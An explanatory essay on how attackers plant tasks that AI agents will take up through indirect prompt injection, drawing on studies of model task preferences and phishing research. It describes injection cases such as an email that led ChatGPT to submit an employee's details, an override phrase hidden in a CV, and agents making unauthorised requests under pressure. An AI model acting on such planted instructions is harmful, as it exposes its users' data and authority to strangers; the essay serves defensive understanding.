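# How attackers make tasks attractive to AI agents, and whether an easy task should raise suspicion

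## What does it mean to shape a task so that an agent will act on it?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions for someone over several steps. It combines a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that lets the model search the web, open files, send email, run code or make payments. The model reads the request, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, and it repeats this until the job is done. The agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow, and many agents have more than one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then those of the user. Under the spec, web pages, emails, attached files and tool results have no authority unless one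 of these principals grants it.

To do its work, an agent has to read text that anyone may have written, such as reviews when it chooses a hotel or messages when it handles the morning's mail. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks on agents, places the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads, because the text alone does not show whether an adversary wrote it. The attacker in *AutoDojo* only needs a place to post something the agent will read, and does not need to know what the user has asked for.

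That is enough for social engineering, which means getting a target to do something harmful by deceiving or persuading it, without breaking its software. Con artists and phishers do this to people. To do it to an agent, an attacker uses a planted task, which is a task, or a step within one, designed so that the agent will take it up. Attackers usually plant it through indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it do something its principal did not ask for.

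Injection works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's text as a single sequence of words. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database engineers fixed that by enforcing a separation between commands and data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything so far. Developers can train a model to prioritize its principal's words, but this only creates a tendency, and attackers can look for wording that gets around it.

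### Four points at which an agent chooses

While carrying out a request, an agent makes many choices that nobody specified. These concern which task to take up, which tool or source to use, which path to follow, and whether to act or stop to check.

When a user tells an agent to go through the inbox and do whatever needs doing, the agent's tasks depend on what is in the inbox, and anyone who knows the address can add to it. An attacker who sends an email controls how urgent it seems, how well it matches the rest of the user's work, and how completely it sets out what to do.

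An agent chooses tools largely by the written descriptions of what they do, and whoever supplies a tool can write its description to attract use. Sources can also be written to attract use. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that placed one, three or five false passages among the ten that a search returned, and varied whether the false passages read like a professor's prose, a news agency report or a rumour.

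An attacker can offer an agent a harmful way to complete a task that the user really did request. In an example from the Model Spec, a user gives an income and a social security number and asks about eligibility for a tax credit. The agent finds a page that offers an instant check through a link that would send both numbers to an unknown site. The attacker's link is the shortest way to get the user an answer, but OpenAI wants the agent to ignore it and answer from official sources.

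The agent's last decision is whether to act or to stop and check. Under the Model Spec, models should ask for confirmation before a potentially costly action when the origin of an instruction is unclear, so an attacker gains by making the check look unnecessary. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested one way to do this. An agent had agreed to help prepare a briefing, but its user had not approved publication. A second agent then pressed for release. When the second agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead, the first agent made an unauthorised request in 58 of 60 cases, compared with 26 of 60 without the appeal, although its permissions were identical. Boots used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger systems.

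Asking a clarifying question can make an agent easier to attack. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 728 scenarios, comparing malicious instructions placed in ordinary tool results with the same instructions placed in the reply to the agent's own question. For OpenAI's o3, attack success rose from 1.8% with tool results to 34.0% with replies. The agent is likely to treat the reply as relevant because it requested the information, and the reply arrives through a channel associated with the user. The attacker must be able to tamper with that reply, which requires more access than posting a hotel review.

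A Google DeepMind paper on "AI agent traps", which The Decoder reported on, sorts attacks by their target: perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics between several agents, or the human supervisor. Sorting them by the agent's choice instead focuses on what the attacker offers and why an agent would accept it.

### Orders and offers

Early injections were mostly orders. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attackers who edited a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to visiting agents, which models not trained against such attacks often followed. Such orders are crude because they openly contradict what the principal asked for, which gives a trained model or a filter something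 to recognise.

An attacker can avoid the contradiction by offering a next step that looks reasonable. OpenAI's main example is an email that outside security researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a colleague's friendly follow-up to a restructuring meeting, with a short list of chores. Some were routine, such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets with finance. One concerned an employee's name and address, which could be found elsewhere in the mailbox. Further down, the attacker wrote that an AI assistant could handle this item, had full authorisation, and should submit the details to a supposed compliance system. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might bear on the process for new employees. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

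The email suited that request well. It was about staff paperwork, it sat in the inbox the user had told the agent to read, and it turned a vague research job into a definite step. It also indicated that someone had approved the step, which a careful agent might otherwise have stopped to check. The Decoder described similar devices in ShadowLeak, an attack on the same ChatGPT research feature: a claim of authorisation, a harmless-looking destination and a note of urgency. The ShadowLeak text was hidden in the email's formatting because it was meant only for the agent.

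The 50% figure applies only to one finished attack on one product, with a user request that happened to suit it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) recorded success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models in a later public competition. Those rates count every attempt the participants made, including failed drafts, so a few attacks could still have worked very often despite the low average.

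From cases like the email, OpenAI concludes that the most effective real-world attacks "increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple prompt overrides". This is a judgement from experience, and OpenAI gives no counts to support it. But the company has an unusually good view of attacks on its own products, and it adds that most of the attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses. It argues persuasively that the rest are hard to filter out because spotting a well-made planted task amounts to spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

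OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker acts for an employer but hears from customers all day, some of whom lie, so a sensible employer expects a few lies to succeed and caps the refunds. OpenAI also compares prompt injection more broadly to scams on people, which The Decoder called misleading. The two differ in at least one way, because a worker who opens a customer's letter knows that a customer sent it, and the liar still has to persuade the worker. An attacker can persuade an agent too, but can also succeed because the model treats the attacker's message as if the employer had written it.

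### The confused deputy

Security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

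No part of the system had malfunctioned. Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each and no way to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user didn't have.

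Agents fit the description closely. The ChatGPT user had given the agent access to the mailbox, so the attacker could exploit that access without having any of their own. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." But the confusion is different. The compiler lost track of whose authority it was using, whereas with an agent, as *Silent Egress* (2026) points out, the doubt is about what the principal intended. A user who asked for thorough research on new employees may or may not have wanted an employee's details submitted to a compliance system, and a token that limits where the details can go doesn't resolve that. This is part of why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage a confused agent can do.

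*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where a genuine user gets an agent to fetch something the user isn't allowed to see, such as everyone's salaries. Planted tasks fit the broader sense, in which the trickster may be a complete outsider.

### Whose clarity?

A task can be clear to an agent because its principal gave a clear instruction or because an outsider made a clear offer. These two cases have very different consequences for safety.

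Clear instructions from the principal leave the agent fewer decisions for an attacker to influence. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests into three groups: those that named the action and all its details, those that named the action but left the details to be read from a document, and those that named no action and deferred to whatever the content called for. Attacks succeeded far more often against the third group. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) found a smaller effect in agents that operate a computer through its screen. With GPT-5.6-Luna, attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time under generic instructions and 36.0% under specific ones; with Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 50.0% and 44.0%. Precise instructions therefore help but are not a sufficient defence, since more than a third of attacks still worked when users had stated both the procedure and the value to enter. OpenAI's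 *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to ask for specific things and to avoid telling an agent to read their mail and take whatever action is needed. However, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that a narrow but incomplete rule for spotting phishing could do worse than general guidance.

Clear instructions from an outsider do not narrow the agent's authority. An invoice with an exact amount, an account number and a due date is easy to pay, and its details show that the writer knows what they want, but not that the principal owes the money or wants it paid. Boots separates three questions that are easy to confuse when a message is fluent: who sent it, whether the evidence supports its claims, and whether the principal has permitted the action. A message can pass on the first two and still fail on the third. The risk is greatest when the principal's instructions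 are vague and the outsider's are precise, because the agent then relies on the outsider's wording for what the principal left unspecified. The ChatGPT user with the restructuring email was in this position.

Who wrote an instruction does not always settle whether an agent should follow it, because principals often delegate their authority. A programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, which explains how to work on the code, no matter who wrote it. The Model Spec allows for this, but it also describes a case where delegation goes wrong. A user tells an agent to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has changed the page to call for switching off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrator rights. Although the user did tell the agent to follow that page, OpenAI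 wants the agent to check with the user first, because a request to apply new security measures is poor evidence that the user wants the old ones removed, however clearly the page sets out the steps.

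## Do AI agents prefer clear and easy tasks?

An attacker who plants a short, clear task with an obvious next step assumes that agents take up such tasks more readily than vague or laborious ones. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Language models tend to choose well-written questions over badly written ones and, when the work is repetitive, shorter jobs over longer ones. But they don't generally choose the easier task, and at least one recent model leaned towards harder ones. In these experiments, the models also chose only among tasks that a user had offered, whereas an attacker offers a task that nobody asked for.

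### Making the model do what it picks

Researchers usually study a model's preferences by asking it to choose between two descriptions, and the answer has no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead studies revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what a model chooses to do rather than what it says it prefers. The researchers showed pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Each model had to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then start that task. The researchers use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

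One experiment offered models a short version of a job and a version twice as long. For example, a model might be offered 20 or 40 temperatures to convert from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three of the six kinds of job were tedious (temperatures, alphabetical sorting, Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms).

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and added 20 of their own in a category they called leisure. To create the leisure questions, they let models write about anything, then wrote questions that would prompt similar text.

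The remaining experiment paired realistic work assignments from different industries, taken from OpenAI's GDPval collection. The software stopped each model after 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose between assignments.

Wang and colleagues compare their design to economics experiments in which people have a reason to choose sincerely because their choices have real consequences for them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody knows how much of a burden, if any, sorting 160 words is for a model. The researchers use output length as a proxy for effort and acknowledge that it may be a poor one. Still, the models in their data acted on their choices as well as stating them.

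### Reading the scores

To turn thousands of choices into a ranking, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives every option a strength, written s, and assumes that the chance of choosing option A over option B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

An option with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain the models' choices.

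Wang and colleagues report the results as Elo scores, the scale that chess players use. An Elo score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, so a lead of 400 points means that one option is ten times as strong as the other. For a lead of d points, the chance of choosing the stronger option is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 204 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 600 gives about 97%.

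The researchers also had to correct for order, because many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. For some of the weaker models, an option's position mattered more than almost anything in its text. On the work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639. Models that reason before they answer had a much smaller order bias, averaging 101 points on those assignments, compared with 417 for models that do not.

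### Tedium, length and effort

The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative, even when both jobs required the same length of output. The difference was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, it correlated with an independent index of general capability at 0.83. Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance because the group is so small.

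The two groups reached this result differently. Among models without reasoning, the more capable ones mainly chose the short tedious job more often. Among reasoning models, the more capable ones did that too, but they also chose the longer creative job more often. Whether they favored the shorter job therefore depended on the kind of work.

If the same holds for agents at work, a shortcut would be most tempting during long, repetitive jobs, which make up much of the work people want agents to do. The experiment did not test this, because both versions of each job were legitimate and neither skipped any steps.

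Models' behavior in their free time is also evidence against the idea that they simply prefer low effort. Wang and colleagues gave each model a computer terminal and web access, and told it to do whatever it liked for up to ten turns. The more capable models made more tool calls and used more of their turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to produce mathematical visualizations such as fractals, while several weak models got confused by the tools and quit early.

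### What made a question attractive

Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, followed by requests to explain a concept and to troubleshoot a problem. Product recommendations and ethical judgments had strongly negative scores for all 20 models. The gap between a model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring categories was typically more than 600 points.

To find out which features influenced such choices, the researchers had the models label a larger set of 514 questions on 15 features. They then estimated each feature's effect, holding the others constant. The table gives four of the largest effects, with percentages calculated from the Elo formula.

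| Feature of the question | Elo difference | Chance of choosing it over an otherwise similar question without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| The answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

The preference for helpfulness is the most useful of these to an attacker, who can present almost any action as helpful. The aversion to harm looks surprisingly weak, but the researchers had already filtered out questions that a model judged harmful, so "high risk" here probably covers milder cases than a real attack. They call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", because a model that can choose its questions never has to disappoint anyone. A choice between Quora questions cannot show whether an agent would be similarly reluctant to interrupt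 its user with a warning.

The evidence that models prefer clear tasks is weaker than the headline result suggests. The models preferred questions labelled good or excellent to those labelled poor, and well-written questions are often clear, but they can also be open-ended. The popular leisure questions mostly invited reflection on abstract subjects rather than setting a definite next step.

The researchers labelled questions as clear, underspecified or ambiguous. Ambiguity is not on their list of features that all the models preferred or avoided. The labelling models also agreed least on ambiguity, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the researchers built the main set of 200 questions, they rejected real questions with unclear phrasing, so that experiment could hardly have detected a preference for clear ones.

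Labels are a weakness throughout. Wang and colleagues caution that an unlabeled feature might explain a preference they attribute to a labeled one. When they replaced each model's own labels with the majority's, the new scores correlated with the original ones at only 0.64, although the main likes and dislikes stayed the same.

### How stable the preferences are, and how widely models share them

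A ranking means little if a model's choices contradict one another, as in a cycle, where it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51), meaning their choices were further from a coin toss. Preferences over work assignments also grew stronger with capability, but the decline in cycles there is less certain because it largely disappeared when the researchers left out models with a strong bias towards one position. Wang and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Yamin and others, who found only moderate consistency in models' revealed preferences.

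Different companies' models ranked the question categories similarly. For a typical pair of models, the rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. An attacker who found a kind of request that suited one model could therefore expect it to suit many others. Models agreed less when ranking work assignments by industry, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest overall and real estate lowest, but some pairs of models had almost unrelated rankings. Models of similar strength tended to agree with each other, so a preference measured on a weak model may be a poor guide to a strong one.

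A developer's instructions can also change these rankings. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a pattern in the internal activity of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, that predicts which task the model will choose and tracks its preferences as they shift with the prompt. The same model can have radically different preferences when it plays a different character, so it is risky to apply a ranking from a bare prompt to an agent whose developer has told it to be, say, a meticulous bookkeeper.

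### A taste for harder tasks

Anthropic has tested its models for task preferences since Claude 4 in 2025, and publishes the results in system cards, the long safety reports released with them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues note that these tests cover five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Agency is roughly how much a task leaves the model to work out for itself.

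Not all AI agents prefer easy tasks. When Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, choose between pairs from a set of 3,600 artificial tasks, it leaned towards hard, open-ended work. *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the model's system card, lists helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty as the best predictors of choice across all the models compared. Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more strongly than any other model's. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for agency, which meant complex tasks with room to explore independently. Urgency, which attackers often add to their messages, was not among the three best predictors.

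This is compatible with an aversion to tedium. A model can avoid converting 160 temperatures, which is easy but dull, and choose to design an experiment, which is hard but varied. "Easy" can mean that each step is simple or that the whole job takes little repetitive work, and these tests separate the two. The preference for short jobs in Wang and colleagues' data concerns only the amount of work.

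The cards for later models cover helpfulness more than ease. *Fable and Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's welfare tests, describes how Claude Mythos 5 had to choose between being more helpful to a user and improving its own circumstances. It chose helpfulness more readily than other recent models, and it cited the user's benefit in 73% of its choices, against at most 48% for the others. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for the newest version, Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found few surprises in the welfare assessment as a whole. These results all concern Anthropic's models, and the 20-model study suggests that other companies' models would differ somewhat on work tasks.

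### Precise wording when instructions disagree

Clear wording may matter more after a model has its task, when it has to decide which of two descriptions to follow. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible descriptions of a mathematical function, then asked a question whose answer would show which description the model had used. They built 550 such conflicts and wrote the descriptions in four forms: formal notation, notation worked into ordinary sentences, plain language without symbols, and sets of examples. They also swapped the order of the descriptions and the form each one took, so that neither could account for the result.

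Of the responses that matched either the formal notation or the plain-language description, 87.45% matched the notation. When the alternative was examples, 93.04% did. Notation worked into sentences did almost as well as notation alone, so the explicit mathematical structure seems to have mattered more than looking technical.

Ease does not explain the result. In a further test, one description was a logical formula that the models had to evaluate, and the other was a complete table where they could look up the answer. The models followed the formula 87.96% of the time, although the table was just as precise and took less work.

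The pattern also varies by subject. When the models were given conflicting versions of dosing and age rules from drug labels, the three written forms had no stable order, and all nine models leaned towards the stricter rule. In programming, the researchers made a function's written documentation conflict with its tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves correctly. The share of responses that followed the tests ranged from 16.5% for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model, to 97.1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

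These results are related to a preference for clear tasks, but the models were given one question and two descriptions of how to answer it, rather than a choice of tasks. Both descriptions appeared in the same prompt with equal standing, so the models had no reason to trust one source more than the other. The study shows that precise wording can affect which of two instructions a model follows when they are otherwise equal. It doesn't show that an agent would follow a stranger's precise instruction over its principal's vague one, as an attacker would hope. The researchers add that the descriptions also differed in length and detail, which may have contributed to the effect.

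The researchers also let two of the models answer "uncertain". DeepSeek-V4 did so in about 6% of trials and GPT-5-nano in about 17%. An agent that behaved this way at work would usually resolve contradictory instructions without telling anyone.

### Do preferences change what models do?

An attacker can use an agent's preference only if it affects what the agent does outside a preference test. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models rank 72 possible donation recipients, then checked whether those rankings affected the models' behavior in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' recommendations closely matched their own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also more often refused to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

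The quality of the models' work hardly changed. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that a correct answer would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on multi-step agent tasks, including web research and hacking challenges, but they ran too few trials to rule out a small one.

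Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models put more effort into writing when an outcome they preferred was at stake, using four kinds of writing, including essays and grant abstracts. They first used each model's choices to rank outcomes, such as which lives are saved or which policies are enacted, and the rankings predicted further choices with 94% accuracy. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the piece written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. A direct instruction to try hard produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models.

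This evidence suggests that attackers gain little from promising a model something it values, and more from telling it what to do. The restructuring email that worked on ChatGPT gave it a specific step to take and offered no reward.

Both studies, though, varied who or what would benefit from the work and kept the work itself the same, so neither tested preferences over tasks. They leave open whether a model is more willing to take up a kind of task that it tends to choose. The nearest evidence is the refusals that Slama and colleagues recorded, because refusing is a decision about whether to act at all, and those refusals did reflect the models' preferences. Preferences may also affect persistence. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values shape their answers, models worked on an agent task that led to a donation, and their persistence depended on who would receive the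 money.

 

Preferences can also fail to carry over from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' answers to separate questions about their preferences predict how they play the final round of several games. Preferences should show most directly in a final round because there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model would win for itself.

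### An assigned choice and an unsolicited task

The experiments on task choice leave out the option to do neither task, which matters most in an attack. In the work of Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, the user offered two tasks and wanted one done, so the model had permission to do either. A planted task comes from someone with no authority to assign it, and it reaches an agent that already has work to do. A ranking shows which of two tasks a model would choose, but not whether it would leave its own work for either. A model that always chooses an essay on silence over a spreadsheet might still work on the spreadsheet when its user asks for it, and ignore instructions on a web page to write the essay.

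The prompts also invited the models to choose by preference, which a working agent's instructions rarely do. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a task is plainly for a user, but that preferences could still emerge when the context is ambiguous. A request to deal with whatever is in the inbox is ambiguous in this way. Ma and colleagues found that attacks against such requests often succeeded, but the vague instructions alone could explain that result. A more direct test would take an attack that works, remove the shortcut it offers, and count how often agents still act on it.

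## What does research on phishing say about why people act on plausible requests?

A planted task is an unsolicited request. For about twenty years, researchers have tested how people respond to such requests, mainly by studying phishing. A phisher sends a message that seems to come from a trustworthy source so that the recipient will click a link, open an attachment or give up a password. Many employers now send harmless imitations to their own staff and record the click rate, the share of recipients who click. These exercises test people at work while they are busy with other things, which is rare in laboratory studies.

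Click rates vary widely between phishing messages. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports click rates among employees of one hospital system of 1.8% for a notice about an Outlook password and 30.8% for a notice about vacation policy. No training programme in the trials described below changed click rates by nearly that much. Much of the research therefore tries to explain why some messages work so much better than others.

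### Rating how hard a message is to detect

*A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) describes a method for rating phishing messages, developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help security managers explain why click rates fluctuated even after years of training. A rater scores each message on its visible cues and on its premise alignment, which is how closely the message fits the recipient's work and expectations.

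Cues are features that might reveal that a message is phishing, such as spelling mistakes, a link whose text hides its true address, a generic greeting or a threat. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, list 23 types of cue. The rater counts every instance, so five spelling mistakes make five cues. One to eight cues count as "few", nine to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many". Messages with fewer cues are harder to detect.

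For premise alignment, the rater scores five elements from 0 to 8 in steps of two and combines them:

alignment = process + relevance + events + consequences − training

"Process" is how well the message mimics a workplace routine, and "relevance" is how much it concerns the recipient's job. "Events" is how well it fits what is happening at the time, such as a holiday or a new director. "Consequences" is how much the recipient might worry about not clicking. The rater subtracts the score for training or warnings about this sort of message. Totals of 18 or more count as strong alignment, 11 to 17 as medium, and anything lower as weak.

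In one of NIST's own exercises, 73 staff in a unit that handled purchasing and administration received an email about an unpaid invoice from Jill Preston, a colleague who did not exist. The email had eight cues, the most that still counts as "few". One was an attachment that the text described as a Word document but that looked like a zip file. About a third of the unit dealt with such matters directly, and everyone was watching for unpaid invoices after a recent real incident, so Steves and colleagues rated the alignment as high. They used their judgement because the formula came later. With the formula, a rater might give 6 for process, 6 for relevance, 8 for events and 4 for consequences, then subtract 4 for training. The total is 20, which counts as strong. Few cues and strong alignment give a rating of "very difficult", and 15 of the 73 people clicked.

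Steves and colleagues applied the scale to seven exercises.

| Message | Cues | Alignment | Rated difficulty | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the institute's director | 7 | High | Very difficult | 49.3% |
| Warning about visits to banned websites | 14 | High | Very difficult | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 8 | High | Very difficult | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | 11 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 11.6% |
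| Valentine's e-card | 13 | Low | Moderately to least difficult | 11.0% |
| Order confirmation | 18 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 9.1% |
| Security token check | 12 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 8.7% |

The reported head counts for the top two rows are inconsistent, so those percentages may be slightly off. Click rates still follow alignment more closely than cue count. The website warning had more cues than the security token message, but its click rate was about five times as high.

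Seven messages is a very small sample, and Steves and colleagues already knew the click rates when they chose the cue ranges, which partly explains the good fit. The scale also counts some features in two opposite ways. Mimicking a business process, for example, makes a message count as easier to detect when scored as a cue, but harder to detect when scored under alignment. Steves and colleagues acknowledge that the same feature can alert one reader and persuade another.

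Rozema and Davis (2025) ran a larger and more independent test in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. They sent each of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology firm one of 19 messages, which the firm's security staff had rated for difficulty. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy messages, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Difficulty still explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked, because most people ignored even the hard messages. The scale is therefore useful for predicting how often a workforce will click on a message, but nearly useless for predicting whether a particular employee will. The hard messages also combined few cues with strong alignment, so the trial can't isolate the effect of alignment.

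### Why fit with a person's job matters

Sending the same message to people with different jobs gives better evidence on fit. In *User Context*, Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018) followed one NIST unit of about 70 people through 15 exercises over four and a half years, and surveyed them after the last three. People noticed different features of a message depending on whether it matched their work, and they interpreted the same features differently. People whose job included paying invoices tended to notice what made the invoice email convincing and discount what was odd about it, while those with no invoicing duties were more likely to notice the oddities.

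People who clicked worried about the consequences of not clicking, such as seeming unresponsive, while those who didn't click worried about downloading malicious software. When a message fits someone's job, ignoring it looks like failing to do that job.

These explanations are people's own, given after the event, and come from a small unit. The researchers surveyed clickers immediately and everyone else a week later, which could account for some of the difference between the two groups.

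Ho and colleagues' results are roughly consistent with the idea that fit matters. The most successful messages concerned vacation policy and the dress code, which apply to all staff. But a notice about open enrolment, the annual sign-up for benefits, also concerned staff broadly and drew only 7.6%. The researchers did not rate their messages for alignment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A familiar sender can matter as much as a familiar subject. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) cites an experiment by Jagatic and others in which university students received phishing emails. When the sender's address was forged to look like a friend's, 72% responded, compared with 16% when the address was unknown.

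### What people check, and what they miss

In their own experiment, Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 students and university staff to judge whether 19 websites were real or fake. Seven were genuine, nine were copies of real phishing sites, and three were fakes the researchers built using more advanced tricks. A twentieth site tested how participants handled a security warning. All the sites worked, and participants could explore them freely. They knew that some were fake, so they were probably more careful than people usually are.

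On average, participants got 11.6 of the 19 right. Age, education and hours spent at a computer had no significant relationship with the score, although a sample of 22 is too small to rule out quite large effects. The five participants who judged only by the content of the page, such as its logos, layout, language and working links, got the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9. Everyone else also looked at the browser's address bar, and some looked for further signs of a secure connection.

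The most successful fake, a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at an address with two v's in place of the w, fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Only one participant spotted the double v. Participants mentioned the level of detail, an animated bear, and the fact that the page did not ask for much information. Six clicked on the logo of Verisign, a company that vouches for websites, and saw a genuine Verisign page about the real bank. One of the people fooled was a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, who recognised part of the address.

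Most participants (77%) also mistook a real page for a fake. It was the brokerage E*Trade's page for mobile users, which had a plain design and another company's web address. When a browser warning appeared on the last site, 15 of the 22 participants clicked "OK" without reading it.

*Deceit and Deception*, a larger study by Tsow and Jakobsson (2007), found that an invented address such as www-wellsfargo.com could get high authenticity ratings if it matched the page's content. Heavy emphasis on security lowered the ratings. People seem to have checked whether the parts of a page matched, which is a poor test because an attacker who writes every part can make them match.

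### Quick reading and easy reading

People who know about phishing can still miss obvious signs of it. Vishwanath and colleagues explain this with two ways of processing a message. Readers using quick, or heuristic, processing rely on a few simple signals, such as a familiar logo or a deadline, while those using careful, or systematic, processing examine whether the message makes sense. In their 2011 model, attention is limited and urgency uses it up, leaving less for details such as an incorrect sender address. A 2016 version adds that people differ in how much they rely on quick processing and in how far using email has become a habit that takes little thought.

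This would help explain the effect of fit, since a message that looks like routine work gives its reader no reason to slow down. But this is an interpretation, and someone could also read an invoice carefully, find that it matches a real supplier and a real order, and still pay the wrong account.

Processing fluency, or how easily people take in information, may also affect what they believe. In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones about as often as chance. Most readers presumably had little else to judge by, so the result does not show how ease of reading affects people's responses to a request they can check.

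Making text harder to read does not appear to make people reason better. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that students made fewer mistakes on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer when the puzzles were in a hard-to-read font. The finding became famous, but in 2015 Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font had no effect on how many puzzles people solved. Hard fonts only slowed people down slightly. There is therefore little reason to expect that making requests awkward to read would protect anyone. The failed replications tested only puzzle-solving, so they do not cast doubt on the experiment on truth judgements.

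### Authority, commitment, time pressure and distraction

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist, set out six principles of persuasion in *Influence* (1984). The two that bear most on whether someone takes up a task are authority and commitment. (The others are reciprocation, liking, scarcity and following what other people do.)

One of Cialdini's examples of authority is a 1966 hospital experiment by Hofling and colleagues. A caller claiming to be a doctor told nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose on a drug's label, and 21 of 22 set out to do it before an observer stopped them. The order resembled their normal work, so it is hard to tell whether they were obeying authority or acting on a request that seemed routine. Compliance also depended on the circumstances, since most nurses refused in 1977 when Rank and Jacobson used a familiar drug and let them consult one another.

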